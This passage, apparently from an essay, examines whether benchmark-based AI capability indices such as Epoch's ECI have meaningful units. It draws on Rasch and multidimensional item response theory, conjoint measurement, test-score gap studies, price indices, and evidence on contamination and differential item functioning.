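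Without the assumption of a shared curve, we can relabel every ability θ as f(θ), for any increasing function f, and give each benchmark a new curve that undoes f before applying the old curve. Every predicted score stays the same, so the new scale fits the data exactly as well as the old one. For example, f could triple all distances above an ability of 2 and leave the rest unchanged. Progress above that level would then look three times as fast.

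Mokken scaling, which Robert Mokken introduced in 1971, does not require the items to share a curve. It assumes that a single ability explains the answers and that a more able model is at least as likely as a less able one to succeed on every item. A stricter version also assumes that the items' curves never cross, which puts the items in a single order of difficulty. The method can show that model B lies between models A and C, but not whether B is closer to A or to C.

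Lewis thinks the choice of curve affects fine details more than the overall picture, because models' ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks. But he also explains that ranks are a terrible scale for progress. If a developer released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, its best model would climb a hundred ranks instead of one for the same improvement. Two scales can therefore correlate at 0.97 and still give very different rates of progress.

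### The defence from conjoint measurement

Supporters of the Rasch model have a defence that doesn't depend on knowing the curve. Abilities can't be laid end to end, as rods can, to establish equal units. But in 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that some quantities can have equal units without this. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, uses only the order of outcomes that two factors jointly produce, such as a model's ability and an item's difficulty.

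Suppose three models have these chances of success on two items:

| | Item X | Item Y (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 27% |
| Model B | 73% | 50% |
| Model C | 88% | 73% |

B does as well on Y as A does on X, and C does as well on Y as B does on X. The steps in ability from A to B and from B to C each exactly offset the increase in difficulty from X to Y, so they are equal, although on item X they are worth 23 and 15 percentage points. This conclusion depends only on which cells of the table are equal, so it would hold under any stretching of the percentages.

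Other pairs of items must lead to the same conclusion, or there is no consistent scale. Luce and Tukey stated the conditions that guarantee this. One of them, double cancellation, involves a third item, Z. If A does at least as well on Y as B does on X, and B does at least as well on Z as C does on Y, then A must do at least as well on Z as C does on X. When all the conditions hold, only the scale's zero and unit remain arbitrary, provided that we combine the two factors by adding. (Multiplying them instead gives the scale of strengths.)

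Success rates that follow the Rasch model meet these conditions. This supports the view, which Truong and Koyejo attribute to Rasch's followers, that his is the only proper measurement model. But the argument doesn't apply to the ECI. Conjoint measurement requires benchmarks to have the same order of difficulty for every AI model, and the ECI's benchmarks don't, because their slopes differ. For example, ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model at an ECI of 140 but easier for one at 150.

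Researchers could try to assemble benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, which Lewis considers much easier said than done. They would also need fresh data to test the result, since benchmarks chosen because they fit the Rasch model will naturally fit it. The conditions concern probabilities of success, which are easier to estimate for AI models than for people. An AI model can attempt the same question thousands of times from the same starting point, whereas a person who has answered a question once can't answer it again as if for the first time.

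### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that psychometricians rarely test whether an attribute is a quantity, with distances that can be compared and added. He considers this an empirical question, and says they assume the answer when they write down a model with a numerical ability. A good fit doesn't show that the assumption is right, because a relabelled scale with suitably changed curves fits just as well.

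Michell also raises a puzzle, which Lewis relays. Suppose test designers remove all error from their items, so that every model above an item's difficulty always succeeds and every model below it always fails. A model that passes the ten easiest items is then better than one that passes nine, but the data don't show by how much. It seems strange that removing error from a test would also remove its information about the distances between models.

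Lewis's partial answer is that an item with a strict threshold shows only whether a model is above or below it, while an item with a gradual curve gives a probability, which contains more information. But this works only if the randomness comes from how ability operates and not from defects in the test. In his example, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will choose her only slightly more often than Bob. The log-odds that Alice gets the job differ greatly between the two employers, although the workers are the same. A logit therefore measures a difference in ability relative to the noise in the test.

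### From log-odds to capability

Even a benchmark that met every condition would have equal units only for the log-odds of answering its own questions. Lewis describes two links between a score and a conclusion, the first from the measurement to the thing measured and the second from there to what we care about. If both links are loose but positive, a higher score still means that a model is probably better. For equal differences in score to mean equal differences in what we care about, both links must be almost as exact as physical laws. They are that exact in sprinting, where someone who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast. But a football player who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better footballer, even though running speed has a good unit.

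On the logit scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is the same size as a rise from 98% to 99% (0.70 logits). Lewis mentions two tasks for which one of these gains would matter far more than the other. An autopilot that succeeds on 2% of flights is as useless as one that succeeds on 1%, so only the rise from 98% to 99% matters. For attempts at scientific breakthroughs, going from 1% to 2% doubles the number of breakthroughs, while going from 98% to 99% adds almost nothing.

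The scale doesn't clearly match people's impressions of the models either. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was perhaps double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people had found GPT-4 the more impressive advance. They suggested that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later progress less striking, or that sparse data had made their estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis offers a simpler explanation, that the distances come from the modelling assumptions and need not match impressions. The mismatch is only weak evidence against equal units, since sparse data could well explain it, but it is relevant because Epoch AI expects equal steps to be equally impressive.

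A scale with a familiar unit has the same problem. If capability were proportional to METR's time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis concludes that the Rasch model can give real distances, but in success at answering questions, which is the wrong quantity, and that Mokken scaling can order models by the quantity of interest but gives no distances. He thinks the ECI has both problems.

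### The comparison with temperature

Temperature is the usual example of successful measurement. Truong and Koyejo compare Rasch's ideal to thermometry, where a mercury thermometer in New York and an alcohol thermometer in London should give the same reading for the same temperature. But Lewis points out that neither liquid expands perfectly evenly, so scales based on them differ systematically. Physicists developed a better scale by refining their theories and instruments together over a long period.

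He thinks AI measurement could develop as temperature measurement did, but doesn't expect this to happen soon. Early thermometers differed by small distortions, whereas some measures of AI show linear progress and others show exponential progress. Physicists also had fixed points, such as the freezing point of water, while AI researchers have very few.

One reader replied that temperature isn't so simple either. A one-degree change is far harder to achieve near absolute zero than at room temperature, so one could argue that the step from 10 to 100 kelvins equals the step from 100 to 1,000. That is a fair point about what a degree is worth, but a kelvin, unlike an ECI point, is defined independently of the instruments used to measure it. Another reader wrote that basically everyone who works on these AI metrics agrees with Lewis. If so, the dispute is more about how people use the graphs than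 about the theory.

### A test-score gap that grows or shrinks

Economists have shown how much the choice of scale can matter. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (Bond and Lang, 2012) examines a finding that the gap in reading scores between Black and white American children is modest when they start school and widens quickly afterwards. Bond and Lang report that most psychometricians accept that relabelling the abilities in an IRT model leaves its fit unchanged.

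They start with an invented example. Children learn three skills in a fixed order. In the first year, two Black children have mastered none and two of the skills, and two white children have mastered one and two. By the second year, every child has learned one more skill. The gap, in standard deviations, depends on what each skill is worth:

| Value of the skills | Gap in year 1 | Gap in year 2 |
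|---|---|---|
| All three count equally | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The second skill counts for almost nothing | 1.15 | 0 |
| Only the second skill counts for much | 0 | 1.15 |

All three scales rank every child in the same order, yet the gap can stay the same, disappear or emerge from nothing.

Bond and Lang then searched for order-preserving scales that would make the gap grow as little or as much as possible in two large surveys. They also looked for the scale that gave the strongest correlation between an earlier and a later test. These are the changes in the gap from kindergarten to third grade, in standard deviations:

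| Survey | Original scale | Least growth | Most growth | Strongest correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth | +0.36 | −0.18 | +0.58 | −0.05 |
| Early Childhood Longitudinal Study | +0.35 | +0.05 | +0.64 | +0.26 |

Some of the extreme scales are implausible because, in the first survey, they are nearly flat for long stretches and then jump. But the scale with the strongest correlation is not extreme, and it turns the growth in the first survey into a slight decline.

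A follow-up, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (Bond and Lang, 2013), replaced each score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. After correction for measurement error, the gap was large and roughly constant across the grades. This method gives the scale a concrete unit, but it measures scores by later education, and using another outcome, such as earnings, could change the spacing between them.

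### A price index that needs distances

The same problem affects estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how the price per token changed between January 2025 and July 2026 for models of equal capability. Following the posted prices of individual models shows a fall of only 0.07 a year in logs, or about 7%, because developers mostly leave old prices alone and release better models at similar prices. To capture that improvement, Zhu fitted a logit-scale ability model to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 AI models and used the abilities in a price regression. The change in the index is

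change in average log price − β × change in average ability

where β, the price gradient, is how much the log price rises with each standard deviation of ability. Stretching part of the ability scale can alter both β and the change in average ability.

Ten benchmarks serve as anchors that link older and newer models. On six of the nine that Zhu could test, models of equal ability from different years scored differently. This could mean that some developers had trained their models on the questions. Dropping those six anchors barely changed the ranking of 496 models (rank correlation 0.998), but it slowed the estimated fall in prices.

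The size of the change depends on how the calculation handles errors in the ability estimates. Zhu compared three methods. The first treats each estimate as exact. The second, regression calibration, pulls imprecise estimates towards the average for models that entered the data in the same month. The third, which Zhu had chosen in advance, repeats the analysis with 20 plausible values for each ability and combines the results.

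| Treatment | Yearly fall with all ten anchors | Yearly fall without the six | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

These figures are in logs. If the estimates are exact, prices fall by 59% a year with all the anchors and by 32% without the six. Nearly all of the difference comes from the price gradient, whose median drops from 1.00 to 0.48, while the rise in average ability barely changes.

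The interval for plausible values includes zero, so that treatment doesn't establish any reduction. This is partly because the plausible values don't account for prices, which weakens the estimated link between ability and price. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is correct. The exercise also can't show that the six anchors are faulty, since the list of suspects came from the same audit. But under two reasonable treatments, a change that hardly affects the ranking cuts the estimated fall by about half or more. All six central estimates are still well above 0.07, so they all support the finding that following individual models misses most of the fall.

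### Claims that need only order

Many useful claims about AI progress would survive any order-preserving stretch of the scale.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Model A is more capable than model B | Order |
| One developer reached a given ability six months before another | Order and dates |
| A given ability now costs half as much as it did last year | Order and prices |
| Open models went from one given ability to another faster than closed models did | Order and dates |
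| The average model from one developer is better than the average from another | Usually distances |
| One upgrade was twice as large as another | Distances |
| Progress has sped up | Distances |
| Each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain | Distances |

Stretching the scale doesn't change a lag measured in months, because it moves both developers' models together. If one developer reaches an ECI of 150 in January and the other in July, the lag is six months whatever number we give that level. But stretching the scale can change whether progress appears to have sped up. If we used each record-setting model's release date as its ability score, the models would still be in the right order, but the trend would be perfectly straight and show no acceleration.

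Stretching part of a scale can change which of two groups has the higher average. Bond and Lang cite a 1983 result that the order of the averages stays the same however the scale is stretched only if the cumulative distributions of the two groups' scores don't cross. For example, if one developer has both the best and the worst model, stretching the top of the scale can put its average ahead of another developer's, and stretching the bottom can put it behind.

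Prices can also be tracked without using distances on the scale, by following the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability. Zhu found that the log of the lowest price fell by 0.46 a year among models above the median ability of January 2025, and by 0.84 a year among models above the 75th percentile. The result still depends on the chosen level and on ranking the models correctly. Across the 20 sets of plausible values, the annual decline for the 75th-percentile level ranged from 0.22 to 1.45.

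A claim that one jump in capability was far larger than another may hold on every plausible scale. Lewis accepts that people can compare gaps of very different sizes, even in something that has no unit. For example, the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. He also accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, its 250th power. An analyst can check whether a comparison holds by trying several scales, as Bond and Lang did. In the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, the gap they studied grew on every scale they reported, by amounts ranging from 0.05 to 0.64.

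When the size of an improvement matters, it may be better to describe it in other terms. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends comparing sample outputs from the old and new models side by side. Lewis leans towards economic measures, such as how much customers will pay for an upgrade. That amount has a real unit, but it measures the upgrade's value to customers, not how much more capable the model is.

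## Whether one number can describe different skills and model generations

Even a claim that only ranks models assumes that a single ranking exists. If one model is better at mathematics and another at programming, no choice of scale can settle which is more capable overall. A one-number index avoids this problem by making two assumptions. The first is that a single ability explains a model's scores on every benchmark, which statisticians call unidimensionality. The second is that a benchmark is equally hard for all models of the same ability, whether they date from 2023 or 2026. A benchmark that violates the second assumption shows differential item functioning, as six of Zhu's anchors appeared to.

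Either assumption can fail without the other. For example, leaked questions can make a benchmark easier for newer models even if every benchmark tests the same skill. But the two failures can also look alike, because if newer models are better at a second skill, the benchmarks that require it will seem to have become easier for them.

### What happens when an index adds coding tests

Suppose an index contains mathematics and coding tests, all with difficulty 0 and slope 1. Model A has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in coding, so it scores 88% and 50%. Model B has an ability of 1 in mathematics and 2 in coding, so it scores 73% and 88%. Because the tests all have the same difficulty and slope, the single ability that best fits each model is the logit of its average score.

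| Tests in the index | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics, one coding | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Three mathematics, three coding | 0.80 | 1.42 |

Adding two coding tests reverses the order, although neither model has changed.

The mix of tests also affects trends. If the best models gain 0.5 logits a year in mathematics and 1 in coding, their average logit rises by 0.63 a year on the first set of tests and 0.75 on the second. An index that replaced saturated mathematics tests with coding tests would then show progress speeding up by a fifth. In a real fit, a lone coding test would also get a shallow slope and therefore little weight. Adding more coding tests would increase the weight of each one.

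### How much a single dimension explains

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI cites this agreement as a reason for having a single index.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Benchmark scores would therefore correlate highly across a set of models from 2023 to 2026, even if the current models had quite different strengths.

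Principal component analysis is a way to count the dimensions in a set of benchmark scores. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first component's share of the variation depends heavily on the data. It was about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used the data behind the ECI. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method to 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got 90% from 19 models on five benchmarks. In people, the first component of a set of cognitive tests typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

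Krakauer also split the models by period and found that the first component's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. But the last period has only four models, few enough that unrelated scores on four benchmarks would give a share of about 60% on average. Several of the benchmarks were also close to saturation by then, which lowers correlations whatever the models' skills are. Krakauer says the data can't confirm a second factor.

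### Claudiness

Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data, but its weights had a recognisable pattern. They were positive for tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as by operating a computer, and negative for tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

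The method could have exaggerated the pattern somewhat. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled in each one from the five most similar models, which tends to make similar models look even more alike. But Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern without filling in missing scores. They looked at the residuals, the differences between a model's actual scores and the scores its single ability predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The two analyses use nearly the same scores, so they don't independently confirm each other.

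Which of two leading developers ranks higher can therefore depend on how many agent tests an index includes, as in the example with Models A and B.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right, the index summarises what developers have chosen to work on, and it could become less useful if they started to specialise.

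### Is general ability just model size?

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything. If extra parameters help with both poetry and algebra, the two skills will correlate across models of different sizes, even if they have nothing else in common.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that model size explains much of the general factor. In open models' raw scores on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a standard factor model found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. The paper then fitted a "structured capabilities model", which uses logit-transformed scores and includes size as a cause of the abilities. In this model no single factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

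However, most of this change seems to come from the transform. When the paper used transformed scores but left size out, the three largest factors held almost the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%. How dominant the general factor looks can therefore depend on the link function. Size explains only part of the correlation between tasks, which fell on average from 0.64 to 0.48 after the paper subtracted the part of each task's scores that size could predict.

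The structured model also predicted results on unseen tasks with a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but chance could easily explain the difference.

A general factor that partly reflects model size can still help compare today's models. Using it for forecasting is riskier, because a developer that improves its models' algebra skills without making them larger would weaken the correlation the forecast relies on.

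### Giving each model several abilities

Multidimensional item response theory replaces the single ability with several. In the version that Krumdick and colleagues use, each question has a loading for every ability, which states how much that ability counts. With two abilities, the chance of a right answer is

P = σ(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the AI model's abilities, k₁ and k₂ are the question's loadings, and b sets how hard the question is. Take a question that needs mathematics and coding equally, with both loadings at 0.5 and b at 1. Model A, with abilities of 2 and 0, has a 50% chance, and Model B, with 1 and 2, has a 62% chance. A strong skill can make up for a weak one in this formula, which isn't realistic for a task that requires both.

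Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used a bifactor model, in which every question depends on a general ability and on one further ability specific to its benchmark. They fitted it to more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered six benchmarks. They estimated that a tenfold increase in a language model's parameters raised general ability by 1.05 units and the ability specific to MMLU-Pro by 0.52. The other five specific abilities changed by 0.13 or less in either direction.

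Models set up to follow instructions in a chat format were 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval, which tests instruction-following, but 1.03 units lower on the ability specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the effect of scaling is a "vector of slopes" rather than one number. The data are observational, so the lower MuSR result doesn't prove that instruction training harms reasoning.

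They also ranked the models by general ability alone. About 90% of the models in the top tenth of the leaderboard stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1%, the ones people care about most, stayed in the top 1%.

#### The cost in data

Each added ability requires another number for every AI model and another loading for every benchmark. Ho and colleagues' fit has only about five scores per parameter. A second ability would add more than 200 parameters, leaving fewer than three scores per parameter. A four-ability version of the ECI variant that includes people had only 6% of the possible scores. Repeated runs gave different sets of abilities until its developers added assumptions about which groups of people are better than others and how successive releases improve.

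More scores alone wouldn't solve this problem, because the data don't determine what the abilities are. We could describe Models A and B by their mathematics and coding abilities, or by the sum and difference of those abilities. With suitable loadings, both descriptions predict every answer equally well.

One solution is to decide in advance which abilities each question needs. *Beyond Scores* (2026) does this for mathematics questions and profiles 41 language models on 35 abilities. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses the question groups set by MMLU's designers. It argues that a structure fixed beforehand is a hypothesis that can be rejected using the data, whereas dimensions that an analyst finds and then names are a product of the analysis.

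The other drawback is that the models no longer have a simple ranking. If Model A is better at mathematics and Model B is better at coding, anyone who wants an overall winner has to choose how much each skill counts. In a one-number index, the selection of benchmarks also determines how much each skill counts, but less visibly.

### Did reasoning models change the shape of the curve?

Suppose a group of old models and a group of new ones have the same ability according to most benchmarks, but on one other benchmark the old models score 50% and the new ones 60%. That benchmark is about 0.4 logits easier for the new models. A fit that ignores this difference in difficulty will count some of the score gap as a difference in ability.

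Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, tested whether something like this happened to hard tasks when reasoning models arrived. They began with METR's data, where the fastest gains appeared to move from easy tasks to hard ones. They compared the actual gains with those from a Rasch model in which a single ability rises over time and nothing else changes. The figures are gains in success rate, in percentage points a year:

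| Time the task takes a person | Before September 2024 | After | After, if only ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

The Rasch model predicts the fastest gains in the same row where the data show them. Scores on easy tasks were near the ceiling and could hardly rise, while harder tasks had reached the steep part of the logistic curve. A single rising ability would therefore produce most of the apparent shift. However, the model predicts much faster gains than occurred on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and much slower gains than occurred on tasks of over 4 hours.

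METR's data can't show why the longest tasks improved faster than predicted, because newer models nearly always ran with newer agent software. Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems that models answer directly, without such software. They had results for 66 models on 1,055 problems, which people had already labelled easy, medium or hard. The analysis had three steps:

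1. Estimate each AI model's ability from the easy and medium problems only, and keep it fixed.
2. Use that ability to predict results on the hard problems, allowing each problem its own difficulty.
3. Estimate how much better than predicted the models released since September 2024 did.

They did better by 0.40 logits, enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. This estimate assumes that hard problems have the same slope as the others. Their slope appears somewhat shallower in the data, which would make the gain 0.74 logits. The effect would disappear only if their slope were about a fifth steeper.

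The 95% interval is 0.16 to 0.67 when Meng and colleagues resample problems and 0.09 to 0.60 when they resample AI models. It includes zero when they resample whole families of models. Without OpenAI's models, the estimate before a small bias correction falls from 0.45 to 0.15. So the effect is probably real for the models in the data, but much of it comes from OpenAI's models.

The result also depends on which problems are used to estimate ability. The uncorrected gain is 0.72 logits when abilities are estimated from easy problems alone, and 0.32 when they are estimated from medium problems alone. An unnoticed ceiling on the easy problems could explain part of this difference. For example, if faulty problems kept the best models from scoring above 95%, their estimated abilities would be too low and their results on hard problems would look surprisingly good.

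A shift of this size is a modest problem for an index. If hard problems carried a third of the weight, a gain of 0.40 logits on them would raise the estimated ability by about 0.13, which would slightly exaggerate the 2024 speed-up. Underestimating the slopes would have the same effect. The extra success on hard problems is a real improvement, but it is specific to hard problems and, as far as these data show, to competitive programming.

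### Equal totals from different answers

Differential item functioning can also occur between models of the same generation. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,348 language models' answers to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Its method extends the Rasch model by placing each AI model and each question on a map. The further apart the two are, the lower the model's chance of answering correctly.

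Questions with the same correct answer often ended up close together. An extreme case is Web of Lies, a task with yes-or-no answers. BgGPT got all 122 questions right where the answer was "yes" and all 128 wrong where it was "no", while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. They scored 49% and 51%, but BgGPT appears to have answered "yes" to every question and Hebrew-Gemma "no".

Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model's score depended on which of its answers were correct. A version of Phi-3 had 3,253 correct answers and ranked 396th on the fitted score, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 had 3,239 and ranked 344th. Without the estimated effect of the answer categories, Phi-3 fell to 814th and DeepSeek-R1 rose to 97th.

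On 2,158 questions, exactly one of the two models was right. That isn't strong evidence against a single ability, because two equally able models that each got a random 56% of the questions right would differ this way on even more, about 2,800. The differences between tasks are better evidence. Phi scored 92% on questions about the order of adjectives and 22% on geometric shapes, while DeepSeek scored 56% on both. Each task had 250 questions, so chance can't explain gaps that large.

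The adjusted ranks may not be correct. In a separate experiment with 17 models, removing similar effects of answer labels lowered the rank correlation with a ranking based on the full text of the answers from 0.98 to 0.88.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions that favour particular families of models, such as Llama or Qwen, after allowing for many dimensions of ability. They then rescored models from other developers on the half of the questions with the smallest family effects. The overall rankings hardly changed on any of five benchmarks. But among pairs from different families originally within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% reversed order on four of the benchmarks, while random halves with a similar mix of questions reversed only 11% to 25%. No family gained consistently, so the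 result mainly shows that a lead of less than one point depends on which questions are in the test.

### The same questions in other languages

Translation is another way to check whether a question's difficulty and slope are stable. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fitted IRT models separately to each language version of two benchmarks, using about 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. For 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.50 for difficulty, 0.35 for the guessing floor and 0.10 for slope. Within a language, separate fits to each half of the models gave similar slopes, so noise alone doesn't explain the low correlation for slope between languages.

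The difficulty of individual questions also changed between languages. On average, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the questions in a translated MMLU differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, after allowing for some languages being harder overall. Poor translations may explain some of these differences.

The poor agreement on slopes matters because slopes determine how much each question counts. The paper selected the most informative half of the MMLU questions in one language and used them to rank models in another language. The median correlation with the ranking from the full test was 0.88 when the selection used a Rasch model and 0.78 when it used a two-parameter model. Larger models might give more stable slopes, but the study did not include any.

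### How contamination imitates progress

Contamination means that a model has seen test questions, or close copies of them, during training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) deliberately contaminated a small Qwen model by training it on ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained only on the ordinary examples, a gain of 0.43 logits if we treat the average as one score. The score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while the score on AMC23, another competition, stayed at 77.5%.

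An index can reveal contamination when leaked questions raise scores on some benchmarks more than on others. Suppose leaks add 0.4 logits to every new model's results on half of the benchmarks, and all benchmarks count equally. The fit will raise the new models' estimated abilities by about 0.2 logits. Their results will then be about 0.2 logits above prediction on the leaked benchmarks and 0.2 below on the others, a pattern that is visible in the residuals. If all the benchmarks leaked equally, estimated ability would rise by the full 0.4 logits and the residuals would not change, because the scores would be identical to those from a real improvement.

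Contamination can also change a question's slope. If weak and strong models have both memorised the answer, the question no longer separates them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that exposure lowers discrimination in this way, and that an old benchmark's useful information increasingly comes from its few hard, unexposed questions.

LiveCodeBench records the date of each contest, so Meng and colleagues could partly check whether leaked problems caused the original effect by keeping only problems that appeared after a model's release. The gain on hard problems was then 0.67 logits before correction, which makes leakage an unlikely cause. However, only about 15% of the results remained, and different models faced different problems.

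### The case for keeping one number

The main argument for a single ability is that it predicts most scores well, as in Ho and colleagues' fit. More complicated models often improve predictions only slightly. In Hardy and colleagues' tests on held-out answers, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual result was 0.23 with one ability and 0.21 with the seven abilities of the bifactor model.

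AI models may also be more uniform than people. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that language models' shared training task, predicting internet text, may dominate their results on many different tests. This argument is less convincing for recent models, whose developers put much more work into training particular skills such as coding.

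The failures of a single number are also easy to find, since anyone can compare a model's predicted and actual scores. A firm that needs a coding assistant can start with the index and then check whether each candidate does better or worse than predicted on coding benchmarks. An unexpectedly high score could reflect a real strength, contamination or a favourable test setup, and telling these apart requires new questions or a repeated test under the same conditions. The difference between predicted and actual scores is least informative for the newest benchmarks, whose estimated difficulties and slopes are the least certain.
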